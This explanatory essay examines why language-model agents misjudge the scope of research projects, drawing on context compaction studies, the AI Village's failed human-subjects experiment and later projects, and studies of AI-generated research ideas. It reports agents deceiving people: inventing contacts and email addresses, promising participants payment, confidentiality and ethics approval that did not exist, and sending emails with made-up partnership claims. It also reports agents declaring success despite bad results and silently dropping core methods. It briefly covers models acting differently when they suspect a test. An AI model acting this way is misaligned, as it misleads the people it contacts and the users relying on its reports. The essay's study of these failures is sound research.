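# Why language-model agents struggle to scope and carry out research projects

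## What a research agent is and what scoping a project requires

A language-model agent is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools like a web browser, a terminal for running commands, or an email account. Some people now give agents whole research projects. A user may ask an agent to compare two ways of training a small model, survey a few hundred people, or repeat the experiments in a published paper, and may also leave the planning to the agent. Part of that planning is scoping, which means fitting the question and the design to the available time, money, access and abilities.

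Agents have often scoped projects badly. In 2025 the AI Village, a project that gives agents open-ended goals and lets anyone watch, asked six leading models to design and run an experiment on human subjects. Tekofsky concluded in *Research Robots*, the project's account of the attempt, that the models could design a good experiment but could not carry it out, though they could carry out a bad one.

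### The loop, the scaffold and the context window

A language model alone takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software carries out actions requested in that text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model first receives the goal, standing instructions and a list of tools. It writes out some reasoning and a request, for example to run a script. The software runs the script and appends the output to the text. The model then takes in the whole text again and writes its next request. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on long-running agents, calls this growing record the agent's "working state", since it holds the job's observations, constraints, partial progress and unfinished subgoals.

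The loop usually ends when the agent reaches a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or when the model writes a message that doesn't call a tool. The software treats such a message as the end of the work, so an agent can end a week-long project after an hour by writing one.

Engineers call the software around the model the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. It supplies the tools and manages the loop, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Claude Code and Codex CLI are well-known scaffolds for programming. In the AI Village, each agent gets a Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the other agents. An agent's abilities depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. For example, a model that easily sends email through a direct connection may get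 stuck when it has to click through Gmail's web page.

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. Windows of that size hold several long books, but a single run on a demanding benchmark produces several hundred thousand tokens. Performance also declines before the window is full. Anthropic describes "context rot", a gradual fall in a model's ability to recall what is in its window as the text gets longer. One cause is that a model relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. Another is that long texts are rarer than short ones in its training data.

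When the record approaches the limit, most scaffolds compact it by having a model write a summary of the work so far, which then replaces the record. Anthropic's version for Claude Code is meant to keep design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details, and it adds back the five files the agent opened most recently. The agent loses everything else unless it wrote it to a file.

Salle and colleagues measured how many of a task's rules an agent's summaries leave out. One of their benchmarks asks an agent to rebuild a piece of software from scratch without copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appear only in the opening message. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt for the summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary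 draws on the one before it, so a rule that drops out does not come back. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The same researchers then looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6% of the statements about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. For the two models with million-token windows, forcing compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference to benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues propose that this is because an agent can reread its own files to see what it is building, whereas instructions about how to work or what to leave alone often exist only in the conversation.

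Some of a research project's material is saved on disk, such as the survey form and the half-written analysis code. But the budget, the promise not to contact strangers and the comparison that gives the study its point may appear only in the first message. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that an agent cannot find errors of this sort by reading the compacted text, because it has nothing else left to check against. It is unclear how often such errors ruin real projects. In the software benchmark, agents that broke the rules had begun breaking them before the first compaction, so forgetting cannot explain why they started.

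### The decisions in a small project

A small empirical study involves about eight decisions, and each of them depends on a fact about the person or agent doing the work.

| Decision | What the researcher must know about their own means |
|---|---|
| Question | Which people, data, machines and permissions they can actually get |
| Design | Whether they can produce every condition in the comparison, including any that need a room, a body or a signature |
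| Sample | What each participant or run costs, and how small an effect the affordable number can reveal |
| Time and cost | Their own working speed, the waits they cannot shorten, and how wrong their earlier estimates were |
| Pilot | How much they can spend on finding out that the plan fails while keeping enough to change it |
| Run | Which steps they can repair alone, and what they have used up so far |
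| Analysis | Which methods they can apply correctly to the data they will really have |
| Stopping | What remains, and whether spending it could still change the answer |

The decisions constrain one another, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a researcher has $300 and five days to find out whether a rewritten consent form is easier to understand than the old one. Each participant reads one version and takes a short quiz, for a fee of $3. The money buys 100 participants, or 50 per version. A standard approximation links the size of each group, n, to the smallest difference, d, that the study can reliably detect:

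n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is measured in standard deviations of the quiz score. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With 50 people per version, d is 0.56. A researcher who expects a difference of 0.5 needs 63 people per version, which costs $378, more than they have. If they also test two more wordings, they have four groups of 25 and can detect only differences of about 0.79 or more. Statisticians call a study underpowered when it is too small to detect the effect being studied, and a more ambitious design makes a study underpowered unless the budget also grows.

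A pilot is cheap by comparison. Ten people cost $30, and leaving them out of the main sample raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.56 to 0.59. The researcher learns from the pilot whether the quiz works and whether the survey shows different people different versions.

The math is simple enough for any current model. It is harder to get the $300, the $3 and the five days right. An agent that assumes a fee it never checked, or money it does not have, will do the arithmetic correctly but get the wrong result.

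### Two kinds of budget

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) divides an agent's resources into two kinds. The internal budget is what the agent's own computation uses up, mainly tokens. In one test, an agent has 2,500 tokens to solve a box-pushing puzzle on a grid, and it fails if it uses more. The external budget is what the agent's actions use up in the world, as in a simulated warehouse where every order of stock costs money, takes weeks and fills shelves. External budgets often include several resources, and easing the pressure on one can increase it on another. For example, more stock brings in more revenue but leaves less space.

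An agent can have plenty of one resource and none of another. The AI Village agents, for example, had two weeks of computing time for their experiment but no money to pay participants.

Lin and colleagues define "budget awareness" as the ability to estimate, partway through a task, how much more the task will need and whether the agent can still finish. If C_k is the amount used up to step k and C_T is the total at the end, the agent must estimate R_k = C_T − C_k. Nobody knows C_T until the work is over, so they ask for a range and allow the answer "impossible". They base the idea on human project managers, who revise their forecasts at every milestone and warn when a deadline has become unrealistic. In the consent-form study, such a manager would notice on day two that only 15 people had replied and change the plan while three days remained.

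### Two senses of situational awareness

Tekofsky thought the experiment failed because the agents lacked the "situational awareness" to design a study they could carry out with their particular abilities. *My pitch for the AI Village*, a forum post arguing for more funding for the project, also says that most of the agents' plans in early 2025 failed because the agents did not realise the limits of their abilities. For scoping a project, situational awareness means an agent's knowledge of its abilities, resources and surroundings. The evidence for this knowledge is in the agent's plans. An agent that schedules interviews in a laboratory it does not have lacks situational awareness in this sense, even if it can fluently describe itself as an AI.

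Writers on AI safety use "situational awareness" more broadly, and often worry instead that a model might behave well only while it believes someone is checking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes self-knowledge, but also the ability to recognise whether one is in a test or in real use, and to act on that. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness", and notes that it is only one of seven components in an earlier dataset on situational awareness.

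An agent can suspect that it is being tested without knowing what it has the resources to do, and this happened in the AI Village. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that early in the year agents occasionally took themselves for humans and planned events that they would attend in person. OpenAI's o3 invented resources such as a phone and a budget. By the end of the year GPT-5.2 had shown no such inventions, but agents more often assumed that they were in training or under test. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reasoned about the date "in this simulation", which was a mistake because the Village's emails went to real people.

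### Three failures with the same symptom

When a project comes back thin, with a small sample and a vague conclusion, the cause may be any of three failures.

The agent may have planned more than it could do. This is visible before any work starts if the plan requires resources the agent doesn't have. For example, an agent with no money might plan a study that needs paid participants, or an agent with ten GPU hours might plan a training run that needs 40.

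An agent may also mismatch its effort to its budget by using less than it was given, even if its plan is modest. Salle and colleagues encountered this when they gave agents ten hours to replicate machine-learning papers. Because agents tend to stop early, the scaffold responded to any message without a tool call with an instruction to take the next step and a reminder that plenty of time was left. Stopping early is a failure only if more work would have improved the answer, and in earlier tests on that benchmark, scores had mostly levelled off within the first hours of a 36-hour run.

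The remaining possibility is that the agent ran something other than what it planned. In the Village experiment, the agents gathered 39 of the 126 responses they wanted and then discovered that they had never put the experimental conditions in place, according to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*. Finding this failure requires comparing the plan with the study as run, element by element. Design fidelity is the share of planned elements that survive. Departing from a plan is often sensible. A researcher who cuts four wordings to two, checks that the study can still answer the question and reports the change has rescoped the study well. It is a failure when the agent loses the part that the question depended on, or writes up the original plan as if it had happened.

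Distinguishing these failures matters because a fix for one can worsen another. An instruction to keep plans small may help an agent that overreaches, but it will make an agent that stops early stop even sooner. One failure can also lead to another within a single project. In the Village, the agents started with an oversized plan and dropped the comparison when they cut the plan down.

### Strength on tasks that a program can score

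A verifiable task is one whose result a program can score, such as making code pass its tests. In an open-ended task, the agent must also decide what counts as a good answer. Most research mixes the two, and scoping is almost entirely open-ended.

Agents of late 2026 are very strong on verifiable tasks, and they finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that bear on AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Agents' judgment has lagged behind: when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, itself a small research project, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models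 such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate as "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Skill at building and running software has still carried over very unevenly to deciding what to build and how much of it, and the reasons need explaining.

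## A human-subjects experiment that agents ran without its experimental conditions

The AI Village's experiment on human subjects began in September 2025. The organisers gave six models two weeks to design, run and write up the experiment: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI. Each model worked on its own computer and communicated with the others in a group chat that the public could read but not post in.

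Tekofsky, one of the organisers, wrote an account of the experiment in October 2025. AI Digest also has a day-by-day timeline, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. Tekofsky's account is the better source for the main facts, while the timeline adds dates and details of the design. Tekofsky reports that the agents worked for 30 hours, but the timeline's figure is 36. According to AI Digest's list of goals, the Village was then running for three hours a day. It ran only on weekdays, so the ten weekdays from 8 to 19 September add up to 30 hours. The timeline's figure probably includes the weekend.

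### The plan

Gemini and Opus 4.1 wanted to study a topic on which an AI might have unusual insight. GPT-5 summarised their ideas and proposed a complete plan, and the others went along with it. The plan was to study how much people trust an AI's recommendations and, according to the timeline, how the AI's personality affects that trust.

Opus 4.1 chose a factorial design, in which researchers vary several features at once and test every combination. Two features had three versions each and one had two, for a total of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions. The agents also wanted five scenarios, so the design required 18 × 5 = 90 variations of the material. These are the "90 experimental conditions" in Tekofsky's account, although the agents planned to divide their participants among only 18. Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 participants.

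Neither account gives the assumptions behind the figure of 126, but it is exactly twice the 63 people per group that the consent-form example needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, conventionally called a medium effect. Spread over 18 conditions, 126 people make only seven per condition, but a factorial design pools conditions to compare larger groups. To test the feature with two versions, the agents would have compared the 63 people who saw one version with the 63 who saw the other, with the remaining features balanced across both groups.

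So the sample was statistically defensible for that main comparison, but too small to show whether the effect of one feature depended on another. The simplest such test would have had four groups of 21, and could have detected a difference only if one feature's effect changed by at least about 1.2 standard deviations depending on the other feature.

The plan's logistics were much worse. Sonnet 3.7 invented rooms, time slots and human experimenters for in-person sessions. It also began a screening form in which it promised participants more than the agents could deliver. GPT-5 separately wrote a survey in which it promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, neither of which existed. It never showed the survey to the other agents or to any participant.

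### From 126 participants to 39 responses

After four days the agents had elaborate plans but no participants. According to the timeline, an organiser then told them to stop documenting software bugs, work out what they could do with a computer and an internet connection, and start the experiment. Tekofsky reports that the organisers sent three messages to keep the agents from misleading people about money, confidentiality and ethics approval. The organisers suggested a design that promised none of these and reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers.

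The agents switched to an online survey. Three of them made Google Forms, but the links returned "page not found" errors when the others tried them. They then picked Typeform, a commercial survey service, and found that a free account allowed only ten responses. The organisers paid for an upgrade. The next day, an organiser had to point out that the materials still promised confidentiality, even though anyone can watch the Village. The agents replaced the promise with a warning that responses would be public.

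Opus 4.1 built the survey, which asked for the last digit of each person's birth year and how they felt about that digit. The agents planned to use the digit to assign people to conditions. Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini filled in the survey themselves as a pilot. Opus 4.1 calculated statistics from the three responses and concluded that the sample was biased, because all the participants were young and had given their gender as "prefer not to say". It missed the more important fault, that all three had received the same survey.

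Recruitment went badly at first. Twitter suspended some of the agents' accounts, Reddit blocked them, LinkedIn's sign-in page kept returning errors, and Discord required them to solve CAPTCHAs. Sonnet 3.7 sent many emails, mostly to addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter. According to the timeline, Opus 4.1 also sent personal emails to more than 25 professors, which brought in almost nobody. The agents ultimately collected 39 responses, mainly from men aged 25 to 34 with degrees.

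On the last day, Opus 4.1 exported the data and found no record of who had been in which condition. The agents had collected the digit but had never built the rule that would use it to assign participants to conditions. Everyone had answered the same questions, so there were no conditions to compare.

### A smaller study that would have fitted

Even 126 participants would not have made this experiment work, because they would all have taken the same survey, leaving no conditions to compare. With the conditions in place, 39 people could have been enough for a modest study. The table applies the sample-size formula from the consent-form example to the agents' plan, the sample they got, and a simpler design. AI Digest did not make these calculations.

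| Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference it can reliably detect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: two versions of the two-version feature | 63 | 0.5 |
| Planned: two versions of a three-version feature | 42 | 0.6 |
| Planned: one single condition against another | 7 | 1.5 |
| 39 people split into two groups | 19 and 20 | 0.9 |
| 39 people who each rate both versions | 39 in both | about 0.45 |

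Suppose people rate their trust on a seven-point scale and the standard deviation is 1.5 points. The planned comparison could detect a difference as small as 0.75 points. With 39 people split into two groups, the difference would have to be about 1.35 points, and few changes in wording have effects that large.

In the last row, each person rates both versions, so differences between people matter less. The 0.45 figure assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two ratings.

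The agents could have written one recommendation in two wordings, one confident and one hedged, and asked people to rate how much they trusted each. People whose birth year ended in an odd digit would have seen the confident wording first, and the rest the hedged one. Typeform can branch on an answer, so the agents could have set the order using the digit they were already collecting. Before recruiting anyone, two agents could have filled in the survey, one with an odd digit and one with an even digit, to check that they saw the wordings in different orders and that the exported data recorded the order.

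In this design, people see both wordings and may guess the purpose of the study. The agents could have guarded against that by also analysing only each person's first rating, though the smallest difference that analysis could detect would be 0.9 again. The volunteers would mostly have been people who already follow AI closely, and the study would still have had no ethics review. But it would have needed no rooms or payments, and two texts instead of 90.

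### The agents' errors and the barriers they met

The agents got 39 responses against a target of 126, partly because they ran into CAPTCHAs and account bans. A human student with a phone would have passed most of the sign-up checks in seconds. But these barriers don't explain the missing conditions, the false promises or the invented email addresses.

Some incidents were a mixture of the two. When o3 tried to join the forum Hacker News, it overlooked the "not a robot" box and waited an hour for a confirmation email that never came. It then ticked the box and failed the audio puzzle that followed. The agents thought the Google links broke because they decayed with use, but Tekofsky suspects that the agents corrupted the addresses when they shortened their memories. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the Village prompts an agent after every 40 actions to write down what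 to keep, and the agent then starts afresh from those notes. An agent that miscopies one character of a long link into its notes will get an error every time it tries the link.

o3 spent almost the whole two weeks logging 26 supposed bugs, and GPT-5 spent most of its time helping. Grok 4 could hardly operate its computer and was playing a game by the eighth day. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 did nearly all the work that led to the 39 responses.

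Tekofsky traces the failure to the step where the agents scaled down the plan, "lost track of their goal" and merged the recruitment form with the experiment itself. Tekofsky adds that recruiting 39 people is an achievement, and that students running a first experiment often make similar mistakes. The comparison is fair for the missing conditions, but a student is unlikely to schedule sessions in rooms that don't exist, as the agents did. Students also usually have a supervisor who asks which group will see what. The agents had one another instead, and none of the three that tested the survey asked this.

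How much the agents did on their own is also debatable. In a later review of the year, Tekofsky calls the recruitment "almost fully autonomous". The agents chose Typeform and wrote their own messages, but the organisers had stopped the first plan, paid for the survey account and suggested the recruitment methods that worked best.

This was a single run, and the review warns against generalising from the Village. Each model has one continuing copy there, which keeps its memory from goal to goal, and these copies were already in the habit of hunting for bugs. During a debating contest the week before, they had dropped the debates to document bugs, and according to AI Digest's machine-written summary, they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they reported. A fresh set of the same models might have lost less time. Working as a group may not have made much difference, since in a few trials where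 one agent pursued a Village goal alone, it usually did about as well as the whole group.

### Other goals in 2025

The agents had overreached in similar ways several times before. During their first goal, a charity fundraiser in spring 2025, Sonnet 3.7 drafted a thank-you email to donors and made up an address to send it to. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that a person had to explain why debugging couldn't get the email delivered. The agents still raised $1,984. Their next goal was to celebrate a story with 100 people in person. o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the other agents believed it was real, and the group lost more than eight hours. The event eventually drew 23 people to a park in San Francisco.

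A few weeks before the experiment, the organisers encouraged the agents to think of physical tasks that people could do for them. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how a scavenger hunt grew within five minutes into the "Global Data Mosaic". The plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors, a story chain across continents and activities timed for 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the one before, and the agents called one another's suggestions brilliant. According to AI Digest's list of goals, they then spent two days failing to share a working link to a Google Form. In the human-subjects experiment, the agents likewise agreed quickly on a large plan and then had trouble with a form for days.

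After the experiment, the agents kept inventing facts and contacts. That autumn the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting a puzzle game and a working website on poverty benefits. Only a few dozen reached a real address, and most contained made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities.

### What newer models did in 2026

In one research project in 2026, the Village's newer models aimed too low. In late May the organisers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 (an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) to fine-tune a leader for the group, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Claude Opus 4.8 joined partway through. According to Tekofsky's July 2026 account, *AIs finetune their own leader*, the agents settled on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They started with 35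 training examples and never used more than 89, although teaching a model even simple behaviour usually takes hundreds or thousands.

The agents got a leader running in the Village on their tenth attempt. It sent a chat message but could not use any other tool. On the third day the organisers told the agents to use the most capable model available, Kimi K2.6, and the agents trained it on 22 examples of its own writing. That leader then directed the others for 20 hours while they built a working dashboard of Village statistics.

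Tekofsky contrasts this with the 2025 experiment, in which the agents had attempted the most ambitious version of the task. (The post says they wanted "over 200" participants, but both accounts of the experiment itself give 126.) In the later project, the agents chose a small model that was too weak to do the job at all. Starting with a small model is often sensible, because each attempt is quick and cheap, but the agents focused on speed and price although nobody had asked them to save time or money. In both years, the agents changed a badly sized plan only after people stepped in. One run of each project is too little evidence for a general trend, however, especially as the tasks were so different.

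The newer agents were better at noticing when an experiment lacked something it needed. Their trained models kept writing placeholders where the current goal should have been, and the agents blamed the training data, but Claude Opus 4.8 suspected the test. It added one line stating the goal and changed nothing else, and one model's score rose from 0.793 to 0.927, according to AI Digest's summary, which is also machine-written. The 2025 agents never ran such a check on their survey.

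Two weeks earlier, the Village's agents had spent 20 hours on a goal of performing novel research. AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026) reports findings from two groups. One studied whether AI models favour their own work when they act as judges, and found that this depends on the judge and the quality of the work. The other measured how teams of agents lose information and pass on errors. The summary isn't enough to judge how good the studies were, but both groups chose to study AI systems, which they could do without recruiting people.

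Goals that depended on people remained difficult. When the organisers repeated the charity fundraiser, the newer agents raised only $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes this mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the 2025 donations had come from viewers. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. In June the agents organised another event in San Francisco, with an experienced human organiser and a paid venue. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to AI Digest (2026).

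The agents ran a proper pilot before that event. Claude Fable 5 went through the materials as "a shy non-technical guest" and found a dead end at one of the activities and wrong times on a sign. The agents fixed both the same day. But agents still made plans beyond their means. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, tried to organise a workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and in its first request to contact speakers, it claimed that the workshop was already organised. The staff eventually told it that the goal wasn't feasible.

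AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page listed no repeat of the human-subjects experiment in late November 2026. Agents must now get the organisers' approval before they contact people or post on websites meant for people, so a repeat would run under different rules. The 2026 projects suggest that newer models would be more likely to notice a missing condition, but finding 126 participants without money would probably still be hard.

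## Choosing a project: how ideas that read well fare when carried out

The Village's human-subjects experiment looked good as a proposal. Research ideas from language models often do, but a proposal's appeal is a poor predictor of how the project will turn out. Researchers at Stanford University measured this in two linked studies. In the first, experts only read the ideas.

### Ideas that experts rated as more novel

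Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one project idea each for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting a model, because such projects need little computing power. A model then rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing whether a person or the agent had written them.

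On a ten-point scale, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the researchers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the agent was not being compared with their best.

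The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement about an idea (0.85) but barely with its feasibility (0.10), so a proposal could score well even if it looked hard to carry out. The agent was told to consider feasibility, but some of its proposals still looked hard. One required fine-tuning BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, which takes many GPUs.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

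The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. They chose topics they knew and were then randomly assigned ideas, 24 from the agent and 19 from people, without being told which. They had three months to finish, were paid $20 an hour and reimbursed for computing costs, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each submitted code and a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results blind.

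| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once the projects were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the AI ideas may not have been worse. Scores given before the projects were a poor guide to scores given afterward. On excitement, the AI ideas that reviewers had rated highest tended to score somewhat lower afterward than the other AI ideas.

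The researchers made about three changes per idea, whether the idea came from an AI or a person. In six of the 24 AI ideas, but none of the human ones, they replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of the six called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer of the proposal thought "could be a major contribution". The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that it was now hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

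These six ideas explain only a little of the drop, since the result held without them. Most of it seems to come from reviewers finding problems in the finished papers that they had missed in the proposals. They had often assumed from a proposal that its method would work, but the papers showed, for example, that an elaborate method for making a model empathetic hardly beat simply asking it for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

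The study provides less evidence about feasibility than the size of the drop suggests. Of the 23 people who started a project and didn't finish, only one stopped because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out. A skilled person with a budget could complete nearly all the other projects. But the people doing the projects repaired the plans as they worked, replacing unsuitable datasets and filling in missing settings, and an agent would have to do this itself. The topics were also chosen to be easy to carry out. The study therefore can't show how often an agent proposes a project it can't carry out itself.

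Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet show a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares papers that researchers published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals that six models based on the literature up to 2025. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. (Agents on two six-day research projects also began with hypotheses that resembled the original researchers'.) In blind review, the proposals came closest to the real papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Published papers are a demanding comparison, since projects that fail often go unpublished. But the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they were probably not good ideas that everyone else had missed. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also compares the overall mix of models'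 ideas with that of published papers, but it does not test whether anyone could carry the ideas out.

### Four projects that agents carried out themselves

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents do the whole project, from the idea to the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. The agents combined pairs of papers, drawn from more than 135 in machine learning, into new ideas. Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed the ideas, and Trehan and Chopra then asked the researchers who wrote the original papers about the ideas' quality and feasibility. Three of the four ideas they took forward failed.

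One project was a planner for unpredictable environments that would search through many possible futures before each move. The agents' proposal listed heavy computation as a pitfall, and two outside experts raised the same concern, but the plan still recommended the project as doable in six hours on one GPU. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in the first hour, and at that speed it would have needed more than 100 hours. Claude Code then replaced the search, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard method. Even if training had been fast enough, the experiment would have been useless, because the agents had picked a test game so easy that both the new method and the one it was meant to beat made almost no serious mistakes.

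The second failure was a plan to train a model of a robot's surroundings on the output of an image-recognition system instead of raw pixels. A researcher who worked on one of the original papers had tried something similar and warned that it can lose the fine detail a robot needs. The plan also assumed a fixed set of recordings, although the method it built on, called Dreamer, has to learn by acting and collecting new data. Claude Code rewrote Dreamer from scratch and mistakenly fed it zeros instead of rewards. The resulting baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

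The third project was meant to teach game-playing programs to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The agents had misread the suggestions for future work in one of the original papers, according to its authors. They produced skeleton code, with a note that it wasn't expected to play well.

Trehan and Chopra chose the fourth idea because it seemed feasible, even though it was less novel. The agents would detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, by asking a model the same thing several times and checking whether its answers disagreed. This needed only sampling and data analysis, with no new model to train. The detector missed 85–98% of the jailbreaks, and the agents then studied why it failed instead. They found that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words each time, so the detector classified those prompts as safe. The paper got into Agents4Science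 2025, a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

Trehan and Chopra estimate that the agents did at least 95% of the design, execution and writing for that paper. But people picked a project within the agents' abilities, which was probably the most important decision. The first three projects had gone ahead despite the experts' warnings because the experts also found them interesting.

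Trehan and Chopra name six recurring failures: falling back on familiar tools from the training data, drifting toward simpler implementations, losing track of earlier decisions, declaring success despite bad results, lacking practical knowledge of the field, and judging experimental designs poorly. The last two harm a project before any code runs. Four projects are too few to show how common each failure is. The fourth project's simplicity may not be the only reason it succeeded. By then, Trehan and Chopra had improved their system, for example by having it prepare several hypotheses instead of one.

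### Testing ideas automatically and feeding back the results

If proposals are a poor guide to results, one response is to run many of them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model proposes changes to a working training program, another turns each change into code, and a cluster of GPUs runs the code and returns a score. They used it on two problems, training a small language model quickly and improving an existing model's mathematical reasoning.

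Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 90% of its own ideas on the first problem and 84% on the second. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, the rates fell to 78% and 42%. The feasibility of an idea therefore depends on which agent carries it out.

Si and colleagues then gave the models the results and asked for better ideas, over ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas each. Some of the new ideas were variants of earlier successes, and others had to be completely different. On the reasoning problem, this search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the speed problem, it cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds; Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

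Researchers can also use the results to train the model that proposes the ideas. Si and colleagues tried this with the open model Qwen3-30B, rewarding each idea according to its score, with zero for ideas that failed to run. The average score rose, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. On the speed problem, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes: swapping one standard component for another, and averaging saved copies of the model. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. Ideas from longer reasoning failed to run more often, so the model learned to reason less.

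Even after this training, the average idea scored lower than the unchanged program. On the reasoning problem, training raised average accuracy from 25% to 34%, counting failed runs as zero, but the unchanged program reached 48%. The model had learned to avoid failure, and a user who tells an agent only to keep its project feasible may get equally cautious proposals. Both problems came with a working program and a score, which most research projects lack.

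### Whether models can pick the better proposal

Carrying out every idea takes a lot of work, so it would help if a model could tell in advance which proposals are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers in the field scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and rated one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other.

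A model has to pick which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the preferences 77% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not reliable. But Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were then among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Skill at other agent tasks therefore does not seem to give a model this kind of judgment.

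Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question shown with them, though the instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

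The benchmark measures agreement with experts' preferences, which depend only partly on feasibility. The experts themselves agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. A model that scores near chance may still be able to find a specific fault. In Trehan and Chopra's project, the evaluating agent correctly reported that the planner's test had been too easy, but only after the experiment had run. Asking a model whether a particular step will work is probably more useful than asking whether the proposal is good.

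### Checking a proposal before approving it

A review of a proposal can usefully start with the part that makes it exciting. If that part is a panel of native speakers or a large training run, the agent should say where it will get it and what it will cost. The reader can then judge whether the project would still be worth doing without that part, which is likely to be the first thing dropped.

Time estimates should come from a measurement, and the agent that will do the work has to make it on the machine it will use. The agent can run a small part of the slowest step, time it and multiply. For the planner that needed more than 100 hours, a few minutes of training would have shown that six hours was not enough.

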